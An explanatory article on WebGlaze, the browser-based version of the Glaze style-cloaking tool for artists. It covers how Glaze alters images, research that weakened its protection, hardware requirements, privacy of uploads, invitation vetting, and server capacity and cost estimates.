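# WebGlaze: the browser version of Glaze for artists without powerful computers

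## What Glaze does and why many artists could not run it

WebGlaze is a free, invitation-only website that runs Glaze for artists whose devices cannot run it well. Glaze is a program from Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's computer science research group at the University of Chicago. It makes small changes to an artwork so that an AI model trained on the altered picture learns a style different from the artist's. The group released Glaze in March 2023 as a desktop app for Windows and Mac that does all its calculations on the artist's computer. WebGlaze followed in August 2023. Artists upload a picture through a browser, and a server does the calculations.

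### Style mimicry

Style mimicry means training an image model on one artist's works so that it produces new images in that artist's style. Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download and modify, was trained on a large collection of captioned images from the web and generates pictures from written prompts. For a famous painter, the name in the prompt can be enough, because the collection already holds many labelled examples. To copy a lesser-known artist, the mimic gathers samples from the artist's web pages and trains the model a little further on them, which is called fine-tuning. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the research paper behind the program, reports that as few as twenty pictures are enough and that fine-tuning took 18 minutes on average on a cheap graphics card. In an early case, a Reddit user trained a model to copy the illustrator Hollie Mengert's style and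 gave the model away. Artists cannot easily withhold samples, since most live on commissions and find customers by posting their work. In the paper's survey of about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists, over half of those who posted their work online had cut back on posting or expected to.

### How Glaze alters a picture

An image model uses an encoder to convert each picture into a list of numbers called features. Fine-tuning on an artist's work links the artist's name to the features those pictures share. Glaze changes the pixels so that these features resemble those of another style, and the model then links the name to that style instead.

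The same laboratory had already built Fawkes, a program that protects photographs of faces in a similar way. When Fawkes was adapted to art, artists rated its protection successful only 41 percent of the time. An encoder for faces mostly records identity, while the encoder of an image generator also records objects, positions and colours. A change that targets all of these at once therefore mostly affects things other than style. Glaze avoids this problem by comparing the artwork with a second version that differs only in style.

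The program first chooses the other style, called the target. It computes the average features of the artist's own works and of each candidate style, ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist, and picks one at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile. Shan and colleagues used 1,119 candidates from a public collection of paintings. The program avoids the closest styles because a shift between similar ones, such as Impressionism and Fauvism, might not visibly change the mimic's output.

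Next, Stable Diffusion repaints the artwork in the target style, such as that of a Van Gogh oil painting, while keeping the subject and layout. This version is only a reference, and the artist never posts it.

The last step computes the "cloak", the set of pixel changes that Glaze adds to the original:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_x| < p$$

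Here $x$ is the original artwork and $\delta_x$ the cloak. $T$ is the target style, $\Omega(x,T)$ the repainted version, and $\Phi$ the encoder. $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two sets of features lie. $|\delta_x|$ stands for how visible the change is, and $p$ is the most that the program allows. In words, Glaze looks for the cloak that brings the artwork's features as close as possible to those of the repainted version without exceeding the limit on visible change. For the calculation itself the team folds the limit into the quantity to minimise:

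$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \big\lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta_x)\big\rVert_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x)-p,\ 0\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two sets of features. LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two images look to people. The second term is zero while the cloak is within the limit and grows once it exceeds the limit. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets that term's weight.

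The program builds the cloak in small steps because it cannot compute the best one directly. At each step it runs the altered picture through the encoder, measures the remaining distance, works backwards through the encoder to find how each pixel contributed, and adjusts the pixels slightly. Shan and colleagues used 500 steps with an encoder of 83 million parameters. The steps must run in order, but each one involves many multiplications that can run at the same time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. In the team's tests on pictures between 512 and 6,000 pixels in size, the process took an average of 1.2 minutes with a Titan RTX, a high-end GPU, and 7.3 minutes with a single Intel i7 processor.

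The desktop app gives the artist two settings. Intensity controls how strongly Glaze alters the image, and render time (labelled "render quality" in early versions) controls how long Glaze searches for a good cloak.

### How well the protection holds

In the team's own tests, with $p$ at 0.05, more than 93 percent of the artists who rated the results judged the protection successful, compared with under 5 percent without Glaze. The figure for Glaze was still 87 percent when only a quarter of the mimic's training pictures were cloaked, and above 85 percent against the countermeasures the team tried. The team acknowledges on its Glaze Project website that Glaze does little for styles a model has already learned, such as Van Gogh's or a popular strain of anime.

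*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Hönig, Rando and colleagues, posed a stronger challenge in June 2024. They treated protected pictures by ten artists with image tools that anyone could download, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results, and asked paid online raters to compare the output with mimicry from unprotected originals. All three protection tools they tested failed, including Glaze 1.1.1, and they found version 2.0 similarly weak. Even switching to a different fine-tuning script, with no attempt to defeat Glaze, markedly weakened its protection. The Glaze team replied that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0, but often reduced image quality, and released version 2.1 to resist it. The team also argued that imperfect protection still helps, as spam filters and virus scanners do. The main difficulty,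 which spam filters do not share, is that an update cannot improve the protection on copies people have already downloaded, so glazing a picture again helps only against people who do not yet have a copy.

Later work has mostly supported the critics. LightShed, a removal program from 2025, learns the recurring patterns that a protection tool leaves in pictures and subtracts them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied it to Glaze's output. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) starts from the same premise as Hönig and colleagues, that the owner must settle on a protection before publishing, while the attacker chooses a method afterwards. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes an attempt to prepare for removal in advance, which used two schemes other than Glaze and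 had little success. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (November 2026) still listed as an open question which methods withstand strong removal, and reported that protection varies considerably between artworks. Glaze may still stop a mimic who takes no countermeasures, but an artist cannot count on it against someone who sets out to remove it.

### The hardware barrier

Artists get whatever protection Glaze offers only if it finishes processing their images in a tolerable time. Reported times outside the laboratory range from under a minute to an hour per image. These reports are anecdotal. Nobody ran the same picture at the same setting on each machine, and the versions of Glaze differed.

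The longest time is the developers' own figure for the first public version, reported by Thacker (2023) in *Glaze protects artists’ images from ‘unethical AI models’*. Spawning's *We tested Glaze art cloaking* gave a time for a recent MacBook. Spawning runs a scheme for opting images out of AI training, and it cited the time in a comparison that favoured its own approach. The blog The Turning Gate described a single attempt on an unspecified computer and called the result unusable because of visible artefacts. Two reports concern machines with NVIDIA graphics cards: a reviewer's test in Tom's Hardware's *Glaze 1.0 Modifies Art to Block AI-Generated Imitations*, and a tweet by the illustrator Super Furet in CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0*.

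| Hardware | Version and date | Setting | Time per image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Personal laptop" | Beta, March 2023 | Highest render quality | About 60 minutes | Thacker |
| MacBook with M2 chip | Early version, undated | Default, as far as stated | About 20 minutes | Spawning |
| Not named | Not named; before the release of Nightshade, the team's second tool | Default (medium) | 42 minutes | The Turning Gate |
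| Desktop PC with RTX 3080 | 1.0, June 2023 | "Faster" / "Slowest" | 45 seconds / 1 minute 40 seconds | Tom's Hardware |
| PC with GTX 1070 | 2.0, April 2024 | Not stated | Under 2 minutes | CG Channel |

The Anti-AIS Organization's *Glaze Download and Use Instructions*, an unofficial guide to version 1.0.1, states that the Mac versions ran only on the ordinary processor, which probably explains why the MacBook was slow despite its fast and fairly new M2 chip. The faster version ran only on Windows and required an NVIDIA card with at least 5 gigabytes of its own memory, so an expensive laptop could be many times slower than a gaming PC.

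Glaze 2.0, released in April 2024, was faster. The team reported a more than fivefold speedup on Macs with Apple's own chips, which would cut Spawning's twenty minutes to about four if it held for that machine. Zhao told VentureBeat that some older GPUs went from four minutes per image to two, and others from 50 seconds to 30. Intel Macs stayed on version 1.1.1 at the time. Artists who also use Nightshade, which aims to spoil the training of AI models in general, wait longer. One of them, Zakuga, told Scientific American that cloaking a single image can take hours.

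These waits add up for an artist who already has a portfolio online. Processing a hundred pictures at twenty minutes each takes a computer more than thirty-three hours, and the artist has reason to start again when a new version of Glaze protects against a new attack.

The app also takes up a lot of disk space. The Turning Gate describes a 207-megabyte download, followed on first launch by another 4.8 gigabytes of resources, which went into a hidden folder. The unofficial guide lists about 5 gigabytes for the GPU version and 3 for the non-GPU version. The team offered no app for phones or tablets.

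### From an offline program to a web service

Glaze made these demands because it was designed to run on artists' own computers. Shan and colleagues assumed that artists had "moderate computing resources (e.g., a laptop)" and would alter their pictures locally before posting them. In an early announcement, the University of Chicago promised software that would cloak images "in minutes on a home computer". Running locally benefited artists who already distrusted what technology companies did with their art, because no picture left their computer. Once the resource files were in place, Glaze worked offline. The app contacted the team's servers only to check for software updates.

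The team made Glaze free but kept its source code closed, saying that publishing the code would make it easier to design attacks against the program. This also makes independent testing harder. Hönig and colleagues could not obtain the code and had to treat the Windows program as a black box.

The team designed Glaze mainly for artists who uploaded their work from desktop computers, but wrote that after the release it ["quickly learned that we were mistaken"](#). Many artists had older computers without GPUs, and many did most of their work on tablets or phones. The team doesn't say how many artists were in either group. It could have found the problem in its large survey before the release, but Shan and colleagues list only opinions of AI art, tolerance for visible changes and the success of the protection as survey topics, and don't mention the devices artists owned.

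People asked for a more accessible version on social media and by email, and by June 2023 the team was planning a web service for that summer. It opened WebGlaze in August, five months after the first release of the desktop app. Artists could now use any phone, tablet or computer with a browser, because the roughly 500 rounds of computation ran on a remote GPU. But they had to upload their unprotected originals to the team's servers, which the desktop app had never required.

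## Sending an image to WebGlaze, or using the desktop app instead

The Glaze Project's WebGlaze page explains how an artist with an account protects a picture through a short web form. The artist logs in, enters an email address for the result, chooses an image and an intensity, and submits the form. The browser sends the image over an encrypted connection to a GPU server at the University of Chicago. The server runs Glaze on it, emails the glazed picture to the artist, and deletes both the original and the glazed copy. IT Brew's *Glaze aims to protect artists from AI* described much the same steps in November 2023.

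Artists should finish editing before they upload. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises resizing and watermarking a picture before running Glaze or Nightshade, because this gives the strongest effect. It also suggests working with a PNG file and converting the result to JPG. The team maintains that cropping or compressing a picture afterwards does not break Glaze, so the advice is a precaution. An artist who wants both kinds of protection should apply Nightshade first and Glaze second. The WebGlaze form applies only Glaze, so that artist still needs a computer that can run Nightshade.

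Some Japanese artists got a "Server 500" error, a general server failure, when their file names contained Japanese characters. Renaming the file with standard English characters should fix it. Other artists see an "invalid page" error because they have clicked their invite link again. The link works only once, to register the account, and after that they need the ordinary WebGlaze address. Anyone who forgets their username can message the team on Twitter or Instagram. Artists who mistype their email address have to upload the picture again, because the server keeps no copy to resend.

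### Choosing an intensity

Intensity is the only setting on the form that affects the picture. Higher values are meant to give more protection but leave more visible marks, especially on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. A cartoonist may therefore find the marks unacceptable at an intensity where an oil painter would hardly notice them. In August 2023, the month WebGlaze opened, the Glaze Project announced a page on how to balance protection against visible marks.

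WebGlaze 1.0 also automatically estimated whether each image had been glazed strongly enough to prevent mimicry. It based the estimate on a distance measured with CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the word "dog". Artists apparently got an error message when the glazing was too weak, since the team wrote after removing the check that there were now "no Glaze errors".

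In late September and early October 2023, the team found through end-to-end tests that the check was unreliable for some styles. These tests judge Glaze by the pictures that a mimic's model generates. The CLIP score was a good guide to whether the new style appeared in those pictures, but it did not measure how much of the artist's own style remained.

Both styles can appear in one picture. Suppose Glaze shifts a realistic charcoal portrait towards the abstract style of Jackson Pollock, a pairing the team uses to explain the program. The mimic's model might then produce portraits with splashes of paint over faces that still look like the artist's charcoal work. The splashes would give the picture a passing score, although the mimic would still have a recognisable imitation.

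In early October the team updated WebGlaze to version 1.1.0 and then 1.1.1, which replaced the score with recommended intensities for each style. When an artist uploads their first picture, the server assigns it to a broad style category and stores the category in their account. From then on, "default" means the intensity the team recommends for that style, and "medium" and "higher" are both stronger.

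The new recommendations are better grounded than the old score because the team chose them by looking at what trained models produced. But WebGlaze no longer checks individual pictures, so getting no error does not mean the protection worked. The November 2026 paper *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* found considerable variation between artworks, which a recommendation for a whole style cannot take into account. The stored category may also be wrong for some of an artist's work. Someone who uploads a pencil sketch first and flat-colour comics later could get the default for pencil drawings each time. The team's instructions don't mention a way to change the category, but the artist can still choose one of the stronger settings.

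Before the change, some pictures that artists had glazed since August passed the CLIP check with weaker protection than the team wanted. The team does not say how many, and its account of the change includes no advice to glaze them again.

A stronger setting may not help against someone who tries to remove the protection. Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 at its highest setting on pictures by nulevoy, an artist who draws in a cartoon style. They found more visible marks across the whole image than with version 1.1.1, and no better protection after they processed the pictures to remove the cloak. According to the release notes in Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024), version 2.0 made less noticeable changes and was more robust, especially for cartoons and other smooth art. One artist's work is a small sample, but it was the kind of art the release was supposed to help most.

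### What happens to the uploaded picture

The unprotected original is the file a mimic would most want. Uploading it to WebGlaze adds little risk if the same picture is already online. The risk is greater for unpublished work, or for a commission the artist has agreed to keep confidential.

The team states that it encrypts all network connections with SSL, a standard method that prevents outsiders from reading data sent between browser and server. The server must then decrypt the picture, because Glaze calculates its changes from the pixels. The glazed image also stays in the artist's mailbox, where the email provider may be able to read it. This exposure is minor, since the mailbox never receives the original and most artists intend to post the glazed version anyway.

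The team also promises to delete both versions immediately after glazing and to keep no images "in any way, shape or form". WebGlaze does keep the account's login details, style category and optional bio introducing the artist to the team. It must also keep a count of uploads, because each account has daily and weekly limits. The team does not say on its WebGlaze page how long it keeps email addresses or whether the server records file names.

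The team says that even its own members cannot see the images, but it does not explain what prevents them. Encryption cannot do so while Glaze is working, because the program needs a readable picture, and the people who run a server can normally access its files. The team may mean that WebGlaze gives its members no way to browse uploads and that the files disappear too quickly for anyone to look. In that case, the artist is relying on how the team has set up and runs the server. Team members can read the bio, but other users cannot.

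WebGlaze now runs on a campus server instead of Amazon's cloud, according to the Glaze Project's WebGlaze page, but the project's general page about Glaze still lists Amazon as the host.

A web search found no privacy policy for WebGlaze, no outside audit and no reported breach. The Glaze Project home page menu doesn't link to a privacy policy either. IT Brew reported that WebGlaze deletes all images, but attributed this to the service's own website, so the evidence for deletion is the team's word. The team has little apparent motive to break it, since it sells nothing and depends on artists' trust. But the deletion routine could still fail, or someone could break into the system, and an artist cannot check for either.

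The desktop app requires less trust than WebGlaze because it works offline. An artist can disconnect from the internet before opening a picture, rather than take the team's word that pictures stay on the computer.

### Which version to use

The team advises artists to stay with the desktop app if it runs well on their computer, because it is likely to be faster, offers a choice of render time, and reduces the load on the server for everyone else. The team does not list privacy as a reason, although it may be the most important one for unpublished work.

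| | Desktop app | WebGlaze |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Windows PC or Mac | Any device with a browser |
| Where Glaze runs | The artist's computer | A University of Chicago server |
| What leaves the device | Requests for update information | The original picture, an email address and the chosen intensity |
| Intensity | Chosen by the artist | Default for the artist's style, or one of two stronger settings |
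| Render time | Chosen by the artist | Always medium |
| Speed | Depends on the computer | Depends partly on how busy the server is |
| Number of pictures | No set limit | Daily and weekly limits |
| Result | Saved in a folder | Sent by email |
| Updates | Installed by the artist | Installed by the team |

The team has not published processing times for WebGlaze. The calculation should be quick on a GPU, but the artist also waits for the upload, for other artists' jobs and for the email. The desktop app will probably finish first on a suitable gaming PC, which glazes a picture in a minute or two. WebGlaze is likely to be faster, even on a busy day, if the artist has an old laptop that takes most of an hour.

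The desktop app is also more convenient for a large portfolio. The reviewer for Tom's Hardware could select several images and an output folder, so an artist can leave a computer to process a batch. The WebGlaze instructions describe choosing one image, submitting the form and waiting for an email.

The Glaze Project recommends WebGlaze to artists in these situations:

- They have no computer, or only an old one.
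- They use a Mac or a Linux computer.
- Their Windows PC has a GPU from AMD or Intel.
- Their Windows PC has one of three NVIDIA models: the GTX 1660, 1650 or 1550.

Most of these recommendations follow from the software that Glaze uses. Glaze and Nightshade both rely on PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library that has problems with the three NVIDIA models. They also need NVIDIA's drivers, and the Glaze Project explains in its Nightshade guide that it does not have time to build its own. Without a usable GPU, the programs run on the computer's ordinary processor, and their speed depends heavily on free memory. The team warns that a 20-minute Nightshade job can take five hours if the artist leaves a web browser, a big game or another large program open. It gives no such figure for Glaze, but the two programs use the same models and similar calculations, so closing other programs is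 worth trying before switching to WebGlaze.

The advice for Mac users may be out of date. In April 2024, the team added GPU support to Nightshade for Macs with Apple's M1, M2 and M3 chips (Glaze Project, *Download Nightshade*, 2024). That month, Glaze 2.0 also brought a large speedup on the same family of chips. Someone with one of these Macs has good reason to try the desktop app first. The advice still makes sense for older Intel Macs.

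Very new graphics cards can also cause trouble. The Glaze Project announced support for NVIDIA's 50-series cards only with Glaze 2.2 for Windows, so owners of these cards may have had trouble with earlier versions. An artist with such a card should update the app before turning to WebGlaze.

### Is render time the only difference?

The Glaze team tells artists in its FAQ that WebGlaze and the desktop app differ only in the choice of render time. This is a fair description of how they alter a picture, as long as both run the same version of Glaze. The server runs the Glaze program itself, and the team does not describe a weaker version for the web.

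However, render time can affect the result. For Nightshade, which has the same setting, the team states that a longer search produces a stronger effect. The same probably holds for Glaze, so a patient desktop user may get somewhat better protection than WebGlaze provides. The gain may be small, because a step-by-step search usually makes most of its progress early. The Anti-AIS Organization's guide says a longer search can also introduce slight visible changes. No published test compares the same picture at medium and at the slowest setting, so an artist cannot tell how much protection an image loses with WebGlaze's fixed setting.

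WebGlaze and the desktop app have not always changed together. WebGlaze reached version 1.1.1 in October 2023, while Softpedia dates desktop version 1.1.1 to February 2024 and describes it as a fix for a bug that left extra marks on pictures. The two programs may therefore have differed even when they had the same version number.

The team's statement omits several facts relevant to an artist deciding where to send a picture: the original leaves the artist's device, the account has upload limits, and the team decides which version of Glaze runs.

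### Updates and old pictures

WebGlaze users do not have to install updates. Once the team puts a new version on the server, WebGlaze applies it to every later upload, including those from artists who would never have updated an app. But users depend on the team to install it promptly.

The Glaze Project team prepared Glaze 2.1 in June 2024 in response to the attack by Hönig and colleagues. In its note on the attack, the team promised the desktop download later that day and the WebGlaze update later that week. No confirmation of the WebGlaze update turned up in the team's later news. The highest version number on the WebGlaze page is still 1.1.1, in the account of the October 2023 change. The page is probably just out of date, but artists can't tell from it whether the server has the newer protection.

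An update also doesn't change pictures that artists have already glazed. The team expects artists to "re-glaze their images as needed" and can't do it for them because it has deleted the files. An artist has to find each original, upload it again within the account's limits, wait for the email and replace the old version everywhere it appears online. Keeping the unglazed originals is important because running Glaze on a glazed copy could add new marks to the old ones. Desktop users also have to re-glaze their pictures, but they can process them in batches.

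Whether glazing pictures again is worthwhile depends on the update and the art. Artists who did so with version 2.0 may have gained nothing against this attack, judging by the test on nulevoy's work. The team reports that 2.1 gives stronger protection than earlier versions, but describes the changes as short-term tweaks. The team first tested the changes against its own reconstruction of the attack. When the researchers shared their code, the team found that the original attack produced better-quality images than the reconstruction, and added the new results to its note.

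The team also found that the attack's effect varied considerably between artists. It was stronger on pictures with clear colours and smooth surfaces, and especially on styles that image models already reproduce well, such as anime and cartoons. The attack replaces many of a picture's pixels with a model's predictions, which destroys more of the original in a heavily textured painting than in a flat-colour drawing. So artists with textured work have more to gain from uploading it again, particularly recent pictures that few people have downloaded.

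## Getting an invitation, and keeping the servers affordable

Artists need an account to upload anything to WebGlaze, and an invitation from the team to register one. The service was already invite-only in November 2023, according to IT Brew.

The Glaze Project's *WebGlaze* page says that the team does not plan to open accounts to the general public because it has promised that the service will always be free to artists. Each picture occupies a GPU for a minute or two, so new users add work without bringing in fees to pay for more GPUs.

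### Who qualifies and how to ask

Any human artist who does not use generative AI can get an invite, regardless of experience, style, skill or medium. The team does not list a weak computer as a requirement, but it asks people whose desktop app runs well to keep using it.

The team turns away "AI artists", adding that they "do not need Glaze anyway", but does not define the term. It clearly covers someone who makes pictures by typing prompts, but may not cover an illustrator who paints by hand and occasionally extends a background with a generative tool. On its general page about Glaze, the Glaze Project offers invites to artists who do "not use GenAI tools". Applied strictly, that condition would exclude the illustrator, though the team would have trouble finding out that they had used such a tool.

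The team's pages differ on how to apply for an invitation. According to the general page, artists can send a direct message to @TheGlazeProject on Twitter or Instagram, or write an email, which is slower. The WebGlaze page, which links to separate instructions, is the better place to start because its description of the servers is more recent.

Neither page lists the proof an applicant should send. According to The Decoder's *Demand for Glaze's AI art protection soars*, the team reviews each application by hand to check that the applicant is a real person and will not abuse the tools. An Instagram message links to the sender's profile, which for many artists is also their portfolio. Email may take longer because the reviewer can learn almost nothing from an address. An artist who applies by email should probably include a link to their work.

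### The backlog of 2024

Manual review became a problem in mid-2024. In May, a Meta executive said the company regarded public Instagram posts as training data for its AI. Emma Everett Johnson of the Utah news site KSL.com interviewed two painters about the plan for *'I feel violated'* (2024). Brian Kershisnik, who sells mostly through galleries, intended to stop posting his art on Instagram. Rose Datoc Dall had spent twelve years building a following there and did not want to start again elsewhere. She could not withdraw her old posts from Meta's training, but she planned to use Glaze on all new ones.

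Many artists seem to have made the same decision as Dall. Zhao reported a large backlog of requests for WebGlaze after Meta's announcement, and The Decoder wrote that artists sometimes waited weeks or months for access. The team has not published how many applications it received, what share it rejected or how long artists typically wait today.

Glaze only partly addressed what Meta had announced. Meta was training its own general model on posts from everyone with a public account, while Glaze targets people who fine-tune a model on one artist's work to mimic it. Glazing new posts could still hinder someone who later collected them to copy that artist, but some artists in the queue may have expected more than Glaze was built to do.

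A long wait also does more harm than with most free software, because Glaze cannot protect copies that people have already downloaded. An artist who applies in June and gets an invite in August must either hold back two months of work or post it unprotected. Artists with a suitable PC could download the desktop app the same day, so the delay fell mainly on the people the team built WebGlaze for.

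The reviewers were also doing research, and Zhao and Shan were travelling to give talks. When a reporter visited for Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), the laboratory had no more than a dozen PhD students and perhaps a handful of undergraduates and high school researchers. At an illustrative five minutes each, 500 applications would take more than forty hours to check.

### Volunteers and conventions

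The team doesn't process every invite request itself. Some volunteers have accounts that can generate invites, and one reported receiving 20 at a time. Small batches limit the damage a careless volunteer can do, because the team can stop supplying that person.

The team also gives out invites at events. In March 2025 the Glaze Project announced on the social network Bluesky that it would bring some to ECCC, a comics convention in Seattle. It hoped to meet people in the artist alley, where artists sell their own work and so need little further vetting. That October it offered about 500 invites to anyone who attended its panel on generative AI at Lightbox Expo, an illustration and animation event in California. The offer did not mention a portfolio check, presumably because the team expected the Friday afternoon audience to be mostly artists, with few AI enthusiasts.

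By late 2025, the time needed to check strangers online was probably holding up applications more than a lack of computing power was. The team offered 500 new accounts in one afternoon at Lightbox, which it would hardly have done if its server were already full. This is only an inference, and the team did not report how many people took an invite or used it.

Conventions favour artists who live nearby or can pay for travel and a ticket. That probably excludes most artists outside the United States, as well as those who draw on a phone because they cannot afford a computer. The online application is still the main route for these artists unless they know a volunteer.

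### What the vetting prevents

Vetting does little to keep Glaze away from people who want to defeat it, because anyone can attack the desktop app without an invite, as Hönig and colleagues did. An attacker who wants thousands of glazed pictures to study can make them on a gaming PC, without upload limits.

The stronger reason for vetting is to protect the server. With open registration, one person could create many accounts to get around the upload limits, or a script could submit pictures all day. Some might do this out of hostility. Soon after Glaze was released, someone anonymously added it to a user-reported list of viruses, and computers flagged the download as malware. Chicago magazine reported that Zhao blamed "tech bros", but nobody knows who did it. Flooding a free web service with junk images would take little more effort. Single-use invites make flooding harder because each additional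 account requires another invite.

The team has to weigh this against the artists whom the review delays or puts off. Beginners may have no public portfolio, whatever the rules promise about experience. Some artists work under a pseudonym and do not want to identify themselves. Others post less because they fear their work will be used to train AI, so they have little online to show a reviewer. No figures exist on how many such artists the team has refused or how many never applied.

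The team could serve most of them with a lighter check, giving new accounts a very low usage limit at once and raising it after the review. A fake account would use a few minutes of GPU time, and a real artist could protect their newest picture on the first day. This would not stop someone who registers hundreds of accounts automatically, so the team would still need some barrier to registration. The team has not announced such a scheme.

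### From Amazon to the basement

WebGlaze first ran on GPUs that the team rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Renting suits a new service with unknown demand because a customer can add machines within minutes and give them up later, but the bill rises with use.

The Glaze Project gives two accounts of how it covered the server bill. On its general page, it says research grants fund the GPU servers "we pay for in the Amazon AWS cloud". On the WebGlaze page, it says it had free AWS credits left over and used some of them before they expired after a year. Both accounts could be true, since grants may have covered what the credits did not, or the credits may have come with a research award.

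The service now runs on a GPU server that the university already owned, in the basement of the team's building. The team doesn't say when it moved the service there. If the team already had the credits when WebGlaze opened in August 2023, they ran out by August 2024, so a move around the middle of 2024 is plausible. But the team could have left Amazon earlier, or paid for the servers after the credits expired. The general page mentions Glaze 2.1, so someone edited it in or after June 2024, but that person may have left the paragraph about Amazon in place even if it was out of date.

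If the move happened in mid-2024, the team would have given up a service that could expand on demand just as a backlog of account requests was growing.

The team calls its campus server "free", in quotation marks. It pays no rent for the machine, but the server still uses electricity and needs maintenance, and a GPU that is glazing pictures is unavailable for the laboratory's research. A university group can manage this arrangement more easily than a monthly bill, because it does not need new money each time an artist uploads a picture.

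New money may be hard to find. Chicago magazine noted that research funding in the field often comes from Google, Meta and other companies that invest heavily in generative AI. The team has ruled out charging artists subscriptions or hidden fees, and it has no plan to start a company. Supporters sometimes help, and in 2024 middle school pupils in Washington, D.C., held a bake sale for Glaze and Nightshade. Such support probably wouldn't cover a large cloud service, so it makes sense for the team to use hardware it already has.

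### Daily and weekly limits

Each invited artist's account has a daily and a weekly limit on the number of pictures, and both reset automatically. The Glaze Project does not publish these limits on its WebGlaze page, but it expects to raise them as it adds users and GPU servers.

The weekly limit caps the total work that one account can create for the servers. The daily limit spreads demand over several days. Without it, thousands of artists could use their whole weekly allowance on the evening after a new version of Glaze came out.

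The main page also shows an estimate of the current load (low, medium or high). An artist who is in no hurry can come back when the load is low, which shortens the wait for everyone else. The estimate does not give a waiting time, so an artist with a deadline cannot tell whether "high" means the email will arrive in ten minutes or the next day.

### A hypothetical week on the server

The work that WebGlaze has to do in a week depends on three quantities:

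$$H=\frac{N\cdot k\cdot t}{60}$$

$H$ is the number of GPU-hours, $N$ the number of active artists, $k$ the number of pictures each artist sends, and $t$ the processing time per picture in minutes. The team has some control over $N$, $k$ and $t$. Invitations limit $N$, and upload caps limit $k$. The fixed render time keeps $t$ down because artists can't choose the slowest setting, although the team has not given this as its reason for fixing it.

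Suppose that 5,000 artists each send two pictures a week and that each picture takes two minutes to process. That would require 20,000 minutes of GPU time, or about 333 hours. A week has 168 hours, so two GPUs running day and night could just keep up. The table shows how the results change with different assumptions. Its last column uses an invented price of one dollar per GPU-hour so that costs are easy to scale; a real price of three dollars would triple them. Amazon's rates depend on the type of GPU and the contract, and the team has not disclosed which machines it rented or what it paid.

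| Hypothetical week, two minutes per picture | Pictures | GPU-hours | GPUs running without pause | Cost at $1 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 artists, two pictures each | 10,000 | 333 | 2.0 | $333 |
| 5,500 artists, two pictures each | 11,000 | 367 | 2.2 | $367 |
| 10,000 artists, two pictures each | 20,000 | 667 | 4.0 | $667 |
| 5,000 artists, ten pictures each | 50,000 | 1,667 | 9.9 | $1,667 |

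In the first case, a year of rented GPUs would cost about $17,000 at the invented price. Doubling the number of artists would double the bill to about $35,000. The second row adds 500 artists, the number of invites the team announced for Lightbox Expo. Two GPUs could no longer keep up, and the queue would grow by about 31 hours of work every week until some artists gave up.

Even the first case would be unpleasant in practice, because artists do not send their pictures at neat intervals. When several arrive at once, some have to wait, and a server with almost no spare time takes very long to catch up. For two GPUs and random arrivals, the average wait before processing starts is roughly

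$$W\approx\frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the GPUs are busy. Here $\rho$ is about 0.992, which gives a wait of about an hour for a two-minute job. A third GPU would cut the average wait to less than a minute. A free service therefore needs noticeably more hardware than the simple division suggests, and some of it will often stand idle.

Sudden rushes are even harder to handle. If a new version of Glaze came out and only 250 of the 5,000 artists each glazed a hundred old pictures again, they would add 833 hours of work. Two GPUs with fewer than three spare hours a week would need six years to clear it, while three GPUs would need about five weeks. With a limit of ten pictures a week per artist, the same group could add at most 83 hours in any one week, which three GPUs could handle without a lasting backlog. Each artist would then need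 ten weeks to finish the portfolio.

Faster software helps as much as extra hardware. VentureBeat's *Glaze 2, new version of anti-AI scraping tool for artists, launches* reports that version 2.0 is between 50 and 500 percent faster, depending on the computer. Even a 50 percent speedup would cut the first case from 333 GPU-hours to 222.

How close the real service comes to any of these cases is unknown, because the team has not published the number of active accounts, the number of pictures they send, the processing time on the server or the number of GPUs. The only user figure comes from Chicago Innovation's *UChicago SAND Lab*, an undated profile of the laboratory, which reports "thousands" of artists using WebGlaze and more than 1.3 million downloads of Glaze. Chicago magazine reported more than 5 million downloads in March 2025, so the profile is probably older than that and excludes artists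 who joined with a convention invite in 2025. Downloads overstate the number of desktop users, because one artist may download several versions, but the gap between thousands and millions is so large that WebGlaze probably serves only a small fraction of the people who use Glaze.

Before the move to campus, when WebGlaze ran on Amazon, processing twice as many pictures doubled the bill. The basement server costs about the same whether it is half busy or completely busy, but once it is full, the team has to find another GPU, lower the limits or slow down the invites.
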